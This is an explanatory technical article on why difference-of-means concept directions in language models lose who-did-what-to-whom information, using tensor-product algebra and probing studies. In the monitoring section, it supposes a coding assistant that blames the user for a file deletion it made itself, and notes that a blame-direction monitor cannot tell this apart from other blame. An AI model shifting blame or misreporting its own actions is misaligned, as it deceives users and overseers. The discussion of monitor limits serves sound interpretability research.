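# What difference-of-means concept directions lose when a concept relates two parties

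## Concept directions and two-place concepts

"Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana" use the same three words but mean different things. Large language models can usually tell them apart when asked who loves whom. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, often want to measure how strongly a concept such as loving, anger, or refusal figures at any point in a text. To do this, they look for a single direction in the model's internal numbers that stands for the concept. A common way to find one is to average the internal numbers over texts about the concept and subtract their average over other texts. A direction found this way for loving may distinguish Ana's love for Ben from Ben's love for Ana, or it may indicate only that the text mentions love.

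### From activations to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. In a mid-sized model, the list has several thousand entries. Every activation in a given model has the same number of entries, so researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the list it receives. Most papers, including *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), call this running total the *residual stream*.

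In a model that generates text, the activation at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so it matters which word's activation one uses. In "Ana loves Ben", the activation at "Ana" cannot reflect anything that follows. At "loves" it can reflect that Ana came first. Only at "Ben" has the model processed the whole sentence. The layer matters too. In the early layers, according to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), information about a concept is mainly at the words that describe it, because the model hasn't yet passed it on to other positions.

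The *difference of means* turns activations into a direction as follows:

1. Collect one set of texts in which the concept appears, D₊, and another in which it doesn't, D₋.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activation at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over several tokens.
3. Average the recorded activations within each set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

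As a formula, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives in this general form:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

Here |D₊| is the number of texts in the set and a(x) is the recorded activation for text x. The vector v is the *concept direction*, or concept vector. The score for a new activation h is the dot product h·v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, first scale v to length one, so the score measures how far h extends along v. The score is one number per token, whatever the concept.

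Researchers subtract an average because activations don't centre on zero. Each activation can be thought of as a part common to all words plus a part specific to the current word, and the subtraction removes the common part. The texts determine what else it removes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference roughly isolates the target concept when everything else has a similar average in both groups. A careful researcher therefore balances names such as Ana and Ben across the groups so that they cancel, and the algebra of that cancelling determines much of what a direction for loving can contain.

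The difference of means is a crude estimate, but there are theoretical reasons to trust it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Belrose that if a linear readout can predict a concept at all, any direction that predicts it must align to some extent with the difference of means. Among interventions that add one fixed vector, moving along the difference of means also has the largest guaranteed effect on the concept. Both guarantees apply to whatever distinguishes the two groups of texts. If the groups are "love" and "no love", the guarantees cover the presence of love but not who does the loving.

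### What the formula leaves open

The researcher still has to decide which texts to average, at which token positions to read them, and what to subtract. Gangloff (2026) singles out these choices in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, which builds such vectors for mathematical concepts. The *contrast set* consists of the two groups of texts and the positions at which the researcher reads them.

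*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds concept directions on request. The agent's instructions are to write 25 pairs of sentences, identical within each pair except for the word that carries the concept, and to vary subject, object and possessive forms across pairs so that the direction doesn't depend on one syntactic frame. This is sound advice for gender, the paper's example concept. But for loving, Ana could easily end up as the lover in half the sentences and the beloved in the other half, and averaging a group of sentences smooths out whatever varies freely within it.

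The genre of the texts also affects the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived directions for an "evil" persona from character descriptions, dialogues and narratives, then added each direction back into the running model. The narrative direction raised the evilness of the model's dialogue by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the dialogue direction raised it by 18.8. The directions therefore carried over across genres, though the dialogue direction had only a weak effect on narratives (3.7 points, not statistically significant). Each genre also brought out different facets of the trait.

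Papers vary even more in which tokens they read. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt, Moskvoretskii and colleagues average over all the tokens the model generates, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* reads the concept word itself. An example in *Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows how much the result can change from one token to the next. It contrasts "The capital of Japan is" with "The currency of Japan is" and translates the difference between the activations back into vocabulary. At "Japan", the difference yields words about places on one side and words about money on the other. At the next token, "is", it yields candidate answers: Tokyo, London, Paris and Beijing on one side, and yen, dollar and yuan on the other. Gangloff suggests that for a relation between two things, the right place to read may be the tokens of both.

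The meaning of a concept direction also depends on which average researchers subtract. For the evil persona, Moskvoretskii and colleagues subtract the average under a prompt that asks for the opposite. When no matched opposites exist, researchers often subtract the average over their whole dataset, and Gangloff subtracts the average over all 201 concepts in his collection. Subtracting the average for texts about the weather from the average for texts about loving leaves a direction that includes everything that comes with people and their attachments. If researchers instead subtract the average for texts about hating, trusting and blaming, they also remove whatever loving shares with those concepts, perhaps including any trace that it involves two parties.

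### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* is a classifier that also computes a score h·w, but it learns w from labelled examples. Training adjusts w until the score, converted to a probability, matches the labels as closely as possible. A researcher can label sentences by who does the loving and test whether a weighted sum of the activations recovers that information. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. A high AUC on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

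*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength, and seeing how the model's output changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues express α as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer, which lets them compare the same model at different stages of training. If adding the "evil" direction makes the text crueller, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, which a probe cannot establish.

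A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. It needs no labels and no concept chosen in advance. Afterwards people, or more often another language model, name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. The dictionary is not guaranteed to have a feature for loving, let alone one for the person who loves.

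Wu and colleagues compared these tools on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using 500 concepts per task. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked better than every other method. The hard cases in the detection test were words with more than one sense. The test did not include role-swapped sentences, so a direction could score very well on it without distinguishing who loves whom.

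### Roles, fillers and argument structure

Being tall is a *one-place* concept because it applies to one thing at a time. Loving is a *two-place* concept because it relates a party that loves to a party that is loved. Each of these places is a *role*, and the person or thing that occupies it is the role's *filler*. The *argument structure* of "Ana loves Ben" consists of the two roles, lover and beloved, and the fact that Ana fills the first and Ben the second. Roles don't depend on word order or on which party is the grammatical subject. In "Ben is loved by Ana", Ben comes first and is the subject, but Ana is still the lover.

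For some two-place concepts, it doesn't matter which party fills which place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) calls a relation symmetric if, whenever x bears it to y, y also bears it to x. Marriage is symmetric, so if Ana is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ana. A relation is asymmetric if it never holds both ways, as with "taller than". Loving is neither, because Ana may love Ben whether or not he loves her back. Someone who knows only that love is present and that the people are Ana and Ben doesn't yet know whether Ana loves Ben, Ben loves Ana, or both.

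Blaming and trusting behave the same way. A patient may trust a surgeon who has no particular view of the patient, while two business partners may trust each other. A driver can blame a mechanic for a crash, the mechanic can blame the driver, and often each blames the other. The topic of a text doesn't determine who blames whom. "The driver blames the mechanic for the crash" and "The mechanic blames the driver for the crash" have the same vocabulary, topic and mood, so anything that measures only what a text is about, however finely, will treat them alike.

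A researcher can easily lose the second party without noticing. Filling one slot of a relation leaves a one-place property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being married to Cleopatra, which is a property of Antony. The same can happen in the texts for a contrast set. A researcher who asks for stories about a trusting character will get stories in which trust is a trait of that character, much like tallness, and may never vary whom the character trusts.

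### Four things a direction might carry

Asking whether a direction "represents loving" is therefore too coarse. The direction might carry at least four pieces of information, and for each piece we can write a pair of sentences that differ in it.

| Information | Sentences that differ in it |
|---|---|
| The relation is present | "Ana loves Ben" / "Ana met Ben" |
| The concept has two roles | "Ana loves Ben" / "Ana is cheerful" |
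| Which filler has which role | "Ana loves Ben" / "Ben loves Ana" |
| Which way the relation runs | "Ana loves Ben" / "Ben is loved by Ana" |

The last two rows look similar but describe different things. "Which way the relation runs" depends on a fixed way of telling the two ends apart, here the order of mention. In "Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana", love runs from the first-named person to the second, and only the people filling the roles change. In "Ben is loved by Ana", it runs from the second-named person to the first, though Ana is still the lover. A direction could therefore encode the presence of love, its two roles and which way it runs through the sentence, yet still not distinguish "Ana loves Ben" from "Ben loves Ana".

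One pair of sentences is not enough to test whether a direction tracks who fills each role. The two sentences produce different activations, so almost any vector, even a random one, will give them slightly different scores. A proper test checks whether the difference follows the roles across many names, verbs and sentence forms. Because a score is a single number, it cannot pick out the lover from an open-ended list of people, though it could indicate which of two parties fills the role if those parties stay the same from text to text, such as the user and the assistant in a chat.

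### Where the recipe is in use

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to 171 emotion words. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, following earlier work on character traits, applied it to evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Arditi and colleagues used it in 2024 for refusal, a model's tendency to turn down requests.

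Anthropic has used some of these directions to assess released models. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, it measured emotion directions while questioning the model about its own circumstances. It often read them at the token that opens the assistant's turn, about 60 percent of the way through the layers, and subtracted the average over neutral factual questions. Anthropic noted that the measurements also respond to surface meaning and context, and interpreted them cautiously. The white-box analysis in its *System Card* (2026) on the 5.1 versions, from September, instead used a network that translates activations into descriptions in words. But a direction takes little compute to measure at every token, which makes it attractive for continuous monitoring. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes one as a real-time measure of whether a deployed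 model is drifting from its intended character. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that a probe's design determines what information it can retain.

If such a monitor ran on a coding assistant, its blame direction might suddenly score high for different reasons. The user may be blaming the assistant for a deleted file. The assistant may be blaming the user, or one of the user's colleagues, for a deletion it made itself. Or the two may be summarising a news story in which a minister blames a bank. The operator would need to check what happened to the file in the first case and whether the assistant is being honest in the second, but could ignore the third. Because the score shows only that blame is present, the operator would have to read the transcript to tell these cases apart.

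## What the averaging cancels, worked out algebraically

To work out what an average removes from "Ana loves Ben", we need an account of how a single vector could represent the sentence. The simplest is a sum of vectors for Ana, loving and Ben, but a sum doesn't depend on order, so "Ben loves Ana" would have the same vector. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this problem with fruit. If a network represents a red apple and a green pear by adding up red, apple, green and pear, it represents a green apple and a red pear identically.

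In *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) model brain scans of people who read sentences such as "The cat chased the dog", and they rule out sums of plain word patterns for the same reason. Their own model still adds patterns, but each pattern belongs to a noun in a particular role, so the cat that chases has a different pattern from the cat that is chased. Because each noun is tied to its role before the patterns are added, the sum still shows who chased whom.

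### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, binds fillers to roles by multiplication. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a grid of products, with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. This grid is the *tensor product*, written f⊗r, and it represents the binding. A sentence is the sum of its bindings, plus a term for the relation.

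Let A and B be the vectors for Ana and Ben, r₁ the role of the one who loves, r₂ the role of the beloved, and p the term for loving. Then:

$$h(\text{Ana loves Ben}) = p + A\otimes r_1 + B\otimes r_2$$

$$h(\text{Ben loves Ana}) = p + B\otimes r_1 + A\otimes r_2$$

Smolensky usually builds the relation into the roles (for example, "loves-agent") or multiplies it in as a third factor. Adding the relation as a separate term keeps the formulas short, and the cancellation works the same way in all three versions.

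A language model's activation is a list of fixed length, so Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the grid out as a list and multiply it by a matrix that converts it to that length. The resulting list fits the activations of several language models at the end of simple sentences fairly well. Averaging before or after the multiplication gives the same result, so most of the algebra can be done on the grid.

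The formula is only useful as a theory of storage if something can get the people back out. Take Ana = (1, 0), Ben = (0, 1), r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1). With these values the grid for "Ana loves Ben" is just a table of who does what:

| | Loves | Is the beloved |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |

We find the lover by multiplying each row by r₁ entry by entry and adding up the products in that row. This picks out the first column, (1, 0), which is Ana's vector. For "Ben loves Ana", the grid has ones in the other two cells, and the same operation gives (0, 1), which is Ben's vector. Smolensky calls this operation *unbinding*.

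Role vectors in a trained network will rarely be orthogonal. Suppose r₂ is (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with r₁. The row for Ben is then (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by r₁ gives (1, 0.6), which is Ana's vector plus 0.6 times Ben's. Smolensky shows how to remove Ben's part by multiplying instead by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with r₂. Here the unbinding vector is (1, −0.75), and multiplying by it gives (1, 0) again. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy point out that a linear probe trained to name the subject of a sentence can be understood as doing the same operation.

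Tensor products are large, since binding a filler with 1,000 entries to a role with 1,000 entries takes a million numbers. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, instead uses *circular convolution*, which sums the tensor product's grid of numbers along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, so that the result has only 1,000 entries. Plate writes "Mark ate the fish" as a vector for eating, plus Mark bound to the role of eater, plus the fish bound to the role of the thing eaten. Unbinding returns a noisy copy of the filler, which the system compares with a list of known items to find the nearest one. By Plate's estimate, a vector with 512 entries can comfortably store three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. Averaging works the same way with either kind of binding, because in both, binding a sum of fillers gives the sum of the separate bindings.

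### The part that flips

Any role-swapped pair can be split into what its two activations have in common and what distinguishes them. If h is the activation for "Ana loves Ben" and h′ the one for "Ben loves Ana", define

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + h'), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - h')$$

Then h = u + d and h′ = u − d. Exchanging the two people leaves u unchanged and flips the sign of d, so everything that distinguishes the two sentences is in d. This is plain arithmetic and holds for any model at any layer, whether or not it uses tensor products. If it does use them, multiplying out gives:

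$$u = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)\otimes(r_1+r_2), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(A-B)\otimes(r_1-r_2)$$

The unchanged part contains the relation, the two people and the two roles, but it associates each person equally with both roles. The flipping part is a difference between people multiplied by a difference between roles, so d is zero if either difference is zero.

Suppose that a researcher's texts about love are *closed under swapping*, meaning that each sentence appears as often as its role-swapped partner. Each +d in the average then cancels with a −d, leaving the average of the unchanged parts. The cancellation is exact, and using a larger model or a better layer will not prevent it. Many researchers come close to this condition unintentionally by having a script fill both slots of "X loves Y" from one list of names.

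*Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (Pustejovsky, 2026) proposes an algebra with a similar split. In it, the product of two vectors has a symmetric part, the ordinary dot product, and an antisymmetric part whose sign depends on which vector comes first. Adding the products for both orders cancels the antisymmetric parts and leaves only the dot product, which measures how similar the two vectors are.

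The unchanged part still contains the term (A+B)⊗(r₁+r₂), which records that two parties fill two roles and might be called the two-place frame. Whether a concept direction keeps this frame depends on what the researcher subtracts. If greeting uses the same two role vectors as loving, and the same names appear in both groups of texts, the frame has the same average in both and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the term for loving minus the term for greeting. Plate allows each relation its own role vectors, in which case some of the frame survives because the roles of loving differ from those of greeting. Even then, the direction contains none of the flipping part.

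Grammatical voice is also in the unchanged part, because swapping the names in an active sentence leaves it active. A direction can therefore reflect differences in voice if one group of texts has more passive sentences than the other.

### Ana and Ben in numbers

With the same vectors as before, each sentence is a list of five numbers. One is for the relation (1 for loving, 0 for greeting), and the other four are the cells of the grid. The role r₁ now belongs to whoever loves or greets (the "doer" in the table), and r₂ to whoever is loved or greeted.

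| | Loving | Ana as doer | Ana as receiver | Ben as doer | Ben as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loves Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben loves Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana greets Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben greets Ana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, loving | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average, greeting | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direction for loving is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both loving sentences score 1 and both greeting sentences score 0, so the direction detects love perfectly but doesn't show who loves whom. Unbinding the average loving sentence confirms the loss, since the lover and the beloved both come out as (0.5, 0.5), half Ana and half Ben.

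Suppose the researcher had instead subtracted one-place sentences, "Ana sleeps" and "Ben sleeps", with the sleeper as doer and nobody as receiver. Their average is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), so the direction becomes (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Both loving sentences now score 1.5, both greetings score 0.5 and both sleeping sentences score 0. This direction keeps part of the two-place frame, since the score rises when there is a receiver, but it still doesn't distinguish the two loving sentences.

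Averaging loses information even when the texts contain no swapped pairs. Smolensky notes that adding two structures can make it impossible to recover which fillers went together. The sum of "Ana loves Ben" and "Cleo loves Dan" equals the sum of "Ana loves Dan" and "Cleo loves Ben", because both contain the same four bindings. An average over many such texts retains who tends to love and who tends to be loved, but not who loves whom.

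### Why a swap can still move the score

In the toy example, the direction uses only the loving coordinate and the flipping part uses only the other four. Real activations don't separate this way. The scores of a role-swapped pair differ by 2d·v, where v is the flipping part. Although d contains no flipping part, d and v need not be perpendicular. For example, the matrix that Zhang and McCoy use to turn the grid into an activation can map two perpendicular vectors to vectors that aren't perpendicular.

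If the term for loving spills over slightly, adding 0.2 to the "Ana as doer" coordinate of every loving sentence, the direction becomes (1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0). "Ana loves Ben" then scores 1.24 and "Ben loves Ana" scores 1.04. This difference comes from a slight preference for Ana as doer, not from a general sensitivity to roles. "Ana greets Ben" also scores 0.2 more than "Ben greets Ana", while "Ben loves Cleo" and "Cleo loves Ben" score the same.

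Under the tensor product form, this is the only kind of shift possible. Writing out the dot product gives

$$h\cdot v - h'\cdot v = g(A) - g(B), \qquad g(x) = \big(x\otimes(r_1-r_2)\big)\cdot v$$

so each name has a number g of its own, and the sentence scores higher when the person with the larger number is the lover. Across all ordered pairs of names these differences add up to zero. Between two parties who never change, such as the user and the assistant in a chat, the shift could be quite consistent. But its sign would be an accident of how the vectors happen to overlap, and nobody would know which way it pointed without testing it.

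### Stories told by the lover

Texts about love often present one role more than the other. For example, a model asked for short stories about love may well write mostly first-person accounts by the one who loves. The flipping parts then no longer cancel, and the direction includes a default role.

Here Ana stands in for the narrator, and the greetings stay balanced. If all the loving texts have Ana as the lover, their average is the vector for "Ana loves Ben", (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting the average greeting gives (1, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The table shows the scores for this direction and for two milder cases.

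| Sentence | Ana is the lover in half the texts | In three quarters | In all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loves Ben | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ben loves Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ana greets Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben greets Ana | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

If three quarters of the texts are told from Ana's side, Ben's love for Ana scores no higher than Ana saying hello, and if all of them are, it scores lower. A researcher who tested this direction only on more stories told by lovers would find that it works very well, even though it misses love directed at the narrator.

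The same could happen to a monitor for blame. If the user blames the assistant in every example that a researcher collects, and the comparison texts have no such slant, the direction will partly measure whether the user is accusing the assistant. When the assistant blames the user, the score might hardly rise. The researcher can avoid this by balancing the roles or by giving the comparison texts the same slant. For instance, if Ana is also the doer in three quarters of the greetings, the direction returns to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

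### Using a role as the label

So far the two groups have differed in their relation. A researcher who wants a direction for roles can instead group the activations by role, but the result then depends heavily on the token.

Take "Ana loves Ben. Ana" and "Ben loves Ana. Ana", and read the activation at the last "Ana", where the model has already processed the whole first sentence. Suppose that the activation there describes mainly the person named, with that person's role attached, so that it is A⊗r₁ in one text and A⊗r₂ in the other. Do this for many names, average each group and subtract. If m is the average of all the name vectors, the result is

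$$v = m\otimes(r_1 - r_2)$$

This is a real role direction. With only Ana and Ben, m is (0.5, 0.5) and v is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) over the four cells of the grid, so either person scores 0.5 as the lover and −0.5 as the beloved. The direction should also work for new names if their vectors resemble the average name vector, which is plausible because activations have a large part in common. If the model adds a role vector to the name's vector instead of multiplying them, the difference is r₁ − r₂, which works for any name.

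At the full stop after "Ana loves Ben", the activation has to cover both people at once. Every such sentence has a lover and a beloved, so the label has to concern a particular person. Suppose the researcher picks one of the two people in each sentence at random and labels the sentence by whether that person is the lover. If each name is equally likely to be picked and to fill either role, both groups have the same average:

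$$p + m\otimes r_1 + m\otimes r_2$$

The difference is zero. The role has vanished, even though unbinding would recover the lover from every single sentence in the set.

The cancelled term comes back if the same person is in every sentence. If Ana is in every sentence and the label is whether she is the lover, the difference is (A − m)⊗(r₁ − r₂), where m is now the average of the other people's vectors. This is nonzero as long as Ana's vector differs from m. So a researcher can look for a direction for "the assistant is the one doing the blaming" at the end of a message, because the assistant is a party to every chat. The same reasoning doesn't support a direction for "this person is doing the blaming" that works at the end of any sentence about anyone, because the person changes from sentence to sentence.

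### A theorem about equal averages

When the class averages are equal, a linear probe cannot find what the subtraction misses. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can predict the label with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem covers all convex losses, those for which the penalty on an average prediction is never more than the average of the penalties. This includes the loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

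If the classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's mean, so its average output is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, always outputting that average would do no worse. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if the means differ, a classifier that ignores its input cannot be optimal under the usual training loss, so some linear classifier must do better.

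They used the result to build a method for erasing concepts, which edits activations as little as possible while making the class means equal. On short biographies, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance after the edit, while the accuracy of a classifier for profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

Some of the theorem's limits matter for roles. It covers only linear classifiers, so a small neural network might still predict the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that some linear scores can still help rank examples when the class means are equal, although a probe trained to the optimum will output a constant and have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on its training data.

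Information can also remain readable within subgroups when the overall means are equal. In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues used the LEACE edit to remove the presence of a chest tube from a model's embeddings, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a probe at the full stop may be unable to read "the person picked is the lover" across all names, yet could read it easily among the sentences in which that person is Ana.

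### Whether to blame the averaging or the texts

Grouping the four sentences about Ana and Ben by relation gives a direction that doesn't distinguish roles. Grouping them by whether Ana is the doer gives (0, 1, −1, −1, 1), which scores 2 when Ana loves or greets Ben and −2 when Ben loves or greets Ana. Both directions come from the same activations and the same subtraction, so the loss in a concept direction built in the usual way comes from the contrast set. The researcher put both orders in one group, usually for the good reason that names shouldn't influence a direction for love.

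Averaging keeps only what is consistent across a group. When the people change from sentence to sentence, the activations at the full stop contain nothing consistent about "the lover", because a different name is bound to that role each time. By the theorem, a linear probe with the same labels and tokens would fail too. A probe can be far more accurate than a difference of means when the difference is small compared with the noise, but not when the difference is zero. To find the role, a researcher has to use a different token, hold one of the parties fixed, or use a method that isn't restricted to one weighted sum.

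### What no mean difference can reach

Some information cannot be recovered from mean differences, however carefully one balances the texts, because it depends on a combination of two things, neither of which predicts it alone. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

Suppose a text says either "Ana loves Ben" or "Ben loves Ana" and then asks either "Is Ana the lover?" or "Is Ben the lover?" Let the activation after the question contain two numbers. The first is 1 if Ana is the lover and −1 if Ben is. The second is 1 if the question is about Ana and −1 if it is about Ben.

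| Text | Question about | Activation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loves Ben | Ana | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Ana loves Ben | Ben | (1, −1) | No |
| Ben loves Ana | Ana | (−1, 1) | No |
| Ben loves Ana | Ben | (−1, −1) | Yes |

The two "yes" activations average to (0, 0), and so do the two "no" activations. The difference of means is therefore zero, and by the theorem no linear probe does better than guessing. Yet the activation completely determines the answer, because the product of its two numbers is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". Lalisse and Smolensky remark that, for exclusive-or, the average of the true cases is not a true case.

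Smolensky found the same pattern in tensor products, using the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by. Whatever vectors one chooses for the letters and positions, the vectors for ax and by have the same sum as those for bx and ay. Likewise, suppose Ana is married to Cleo and Ben to Dan. "Ana loves Cleo" and "Ben loves Dan" have the same average as "Ana loves Dan" and "Ben loves Cleo". If an activation contains only the sum of these bindings, no difference of means can separate people who love their own spouse from people who love someone else's.

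A language model that answers such questions correctly must combine the two pieces of information somewhere. If a later layer writes the result into the activation as a separate number, the averages for "yes" and "no" differ at that layer, and a difference of means will find a direction for the result. That direction would represent "yes", so reading it as "Ana is the lover" would still require knowing whom the question was about.

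## Probing sentences for who did what to whom

Averaging can only lose information that the activations contain. Language models can usually answer who loves whom, so they must work out the roles at some point. But a model could do this only after the question arrives, by drawing on the activations at the individual words. The activation at the full stop of "Ana loves Ben" might then contain almost no information about roles for averaging to lose.

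Two groups have studied that full stop, with seemingly opposite results. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found only weak traces of roles there. Zhang and McCoy could identify the subject of a sentence from a single activation almost without error. Whether the sentences vary in word order explains much of the disagreement.

### How similar role-swapped sentences are

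Denning and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to represent roles, so they left out chat models, which get further training from human feedback. They studied BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. All four are old and small by current standards.

They started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Either person could plausibly save the other, so common sense doesn't reveal the roles. They then wrote four variants of each sentence.

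| Variant | Who saves whom | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Different |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Different |

They recorded one activation per sentence, at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole text. They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one.

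In all four models, the activation for "The lawyer saved the author" was more similar to that for "The author saved the lawyer" than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer". Switching to the passive therefore changed the activation more than reversing the roles did. This held on average and for most individual sentences. By contrast, about 120 students who rated pairs of sentences for similarity from 1 to 100 judged the passive much closer to the original than the reversed sentence. They rated the reversed sentence as no more similar to the original than the variant that differed in everything.

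But a high similarity doesn't mean that the roles are missing. If u is the part that a role-swapped pair shares and d is the part that flips, and the two activations are equally long, then

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{|u|^2 - |d|^2}{|u|^2 + |d|^2}$$

A similarity of 0.9, for example, means that the flipping part is 23 percent as long as the shared part. That could be enough for a probe, which doesn't have to use the rest of the activation. The passive moves the activation further, as expected, since it also adds the words "was" and "by". The experiment shows that roles are a small part of the activation, but testing whether they can be read from it requires a classifier.

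### Same roles or different roles

For their second experiment, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving. The sentences form 50 sets, each with its own two people and object, such as a man, a woman and some milk. Each set uses 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "The woman was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". Every construction appears twice, once with each person as the giver. Using 12 constructions makes shortcuts much harder for a classifier, which could solve the task with only actives and passives by combining the order of the nouns with the presence of "by".

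The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a linear probe that compares its score with a cutoff. It took the difference between the activations of two sentences from the same set and had to decide whether the sentences had the same giver. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs. The same 50 sets of nouns appeared in training and testing, so the test covered new constructions but not new people.

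In many layers the classifier did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but mostly by less than ten percentage points. It did best in the fifth layer of GPT-2, where the 95 percent confidence interval for average accuracy was 59 to 67 percent. Even there, accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the two test constructions, and in nearly 35 percent of cases it was no better than guessing. As a rough human comparison, 70.3 percent of raters rated a pair with the same giver as more similar than a pair with different givers.

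The researchers had more success with BERT's *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. Each head weights how much one token draws on another. For each head, they took ten weights per sentence between the verb, the two people and the object, and gave the classifier the weights for both sentences. The best of the 144 heads reached 79 percent accuracy, which hardly depended on how much the two constructions differed. In this head, the verb drew more on the giver than on the recipient in most constructions, wherever the giver stood in the sentence.

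Few heads were this good. *Do Large Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a shorter conference version of the study, compares the heads on the constructions that the human raters saw. The best head reached 83 percent, while the others averaged 49.8 percent. BERT therefore computes something close to roles in at least one head, but a head's weights are not part of the activations that researchers use to build concept directions.

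### What a linear classifier can do with a pair

Detecting whether two sentences have the same giver is a strange task for a linear classifier. Suppose the activations encode the giver perfectly, as 1 if the man gives and −1 if the woman gives. If the researcher always subtracts the passive sentence's activations from the active sentence's, the possible results are as follows.

| Giver in the active sentence | Giver in the passive sentence | Difference | Correct answer |
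|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 0 | Same |
| Woman | Woman | 0 | Same |
| Man | Woman | 2 | Different |
| Woman | Man | −2 | Different |

The "same" pairs lie between the two "different" pairs, so no single cutoff separates "same" from "different". A cutoff at 1 classifies three of the four pairs correctly. This is the exclusive-or problem again. The giver can be read from each sentence, but whether the givers match depends on the combination.

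The limit of three in four applies to any activations, however they encode roles. Let a₁ and b₁ be the activations for the two versions of one construction, with the man and the woman as giver, and let a₂ and b₂ be the same for another construction. Then

$$(a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 - b_2) = (a_1 - b_2) + (b_1 - a_2)$$

The differences on the left come from pairs with the same giver, and those on the right from pairs with different givers. Whatever weights the classifier uses, the two sides have the same total score, so it can't put both "same" pairs above the cutoff and both "different" pairs below it, or the reverse. The test set contained exactly these four pairs for every set of nouns, which caps accuracy at 75 percent. The cap is the same if the researcher joins the two lists of numbers end to end, as Denning and colleagues did with the attention weights. Randomizing the order within each pair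 doesn't raise it either, except by luck.

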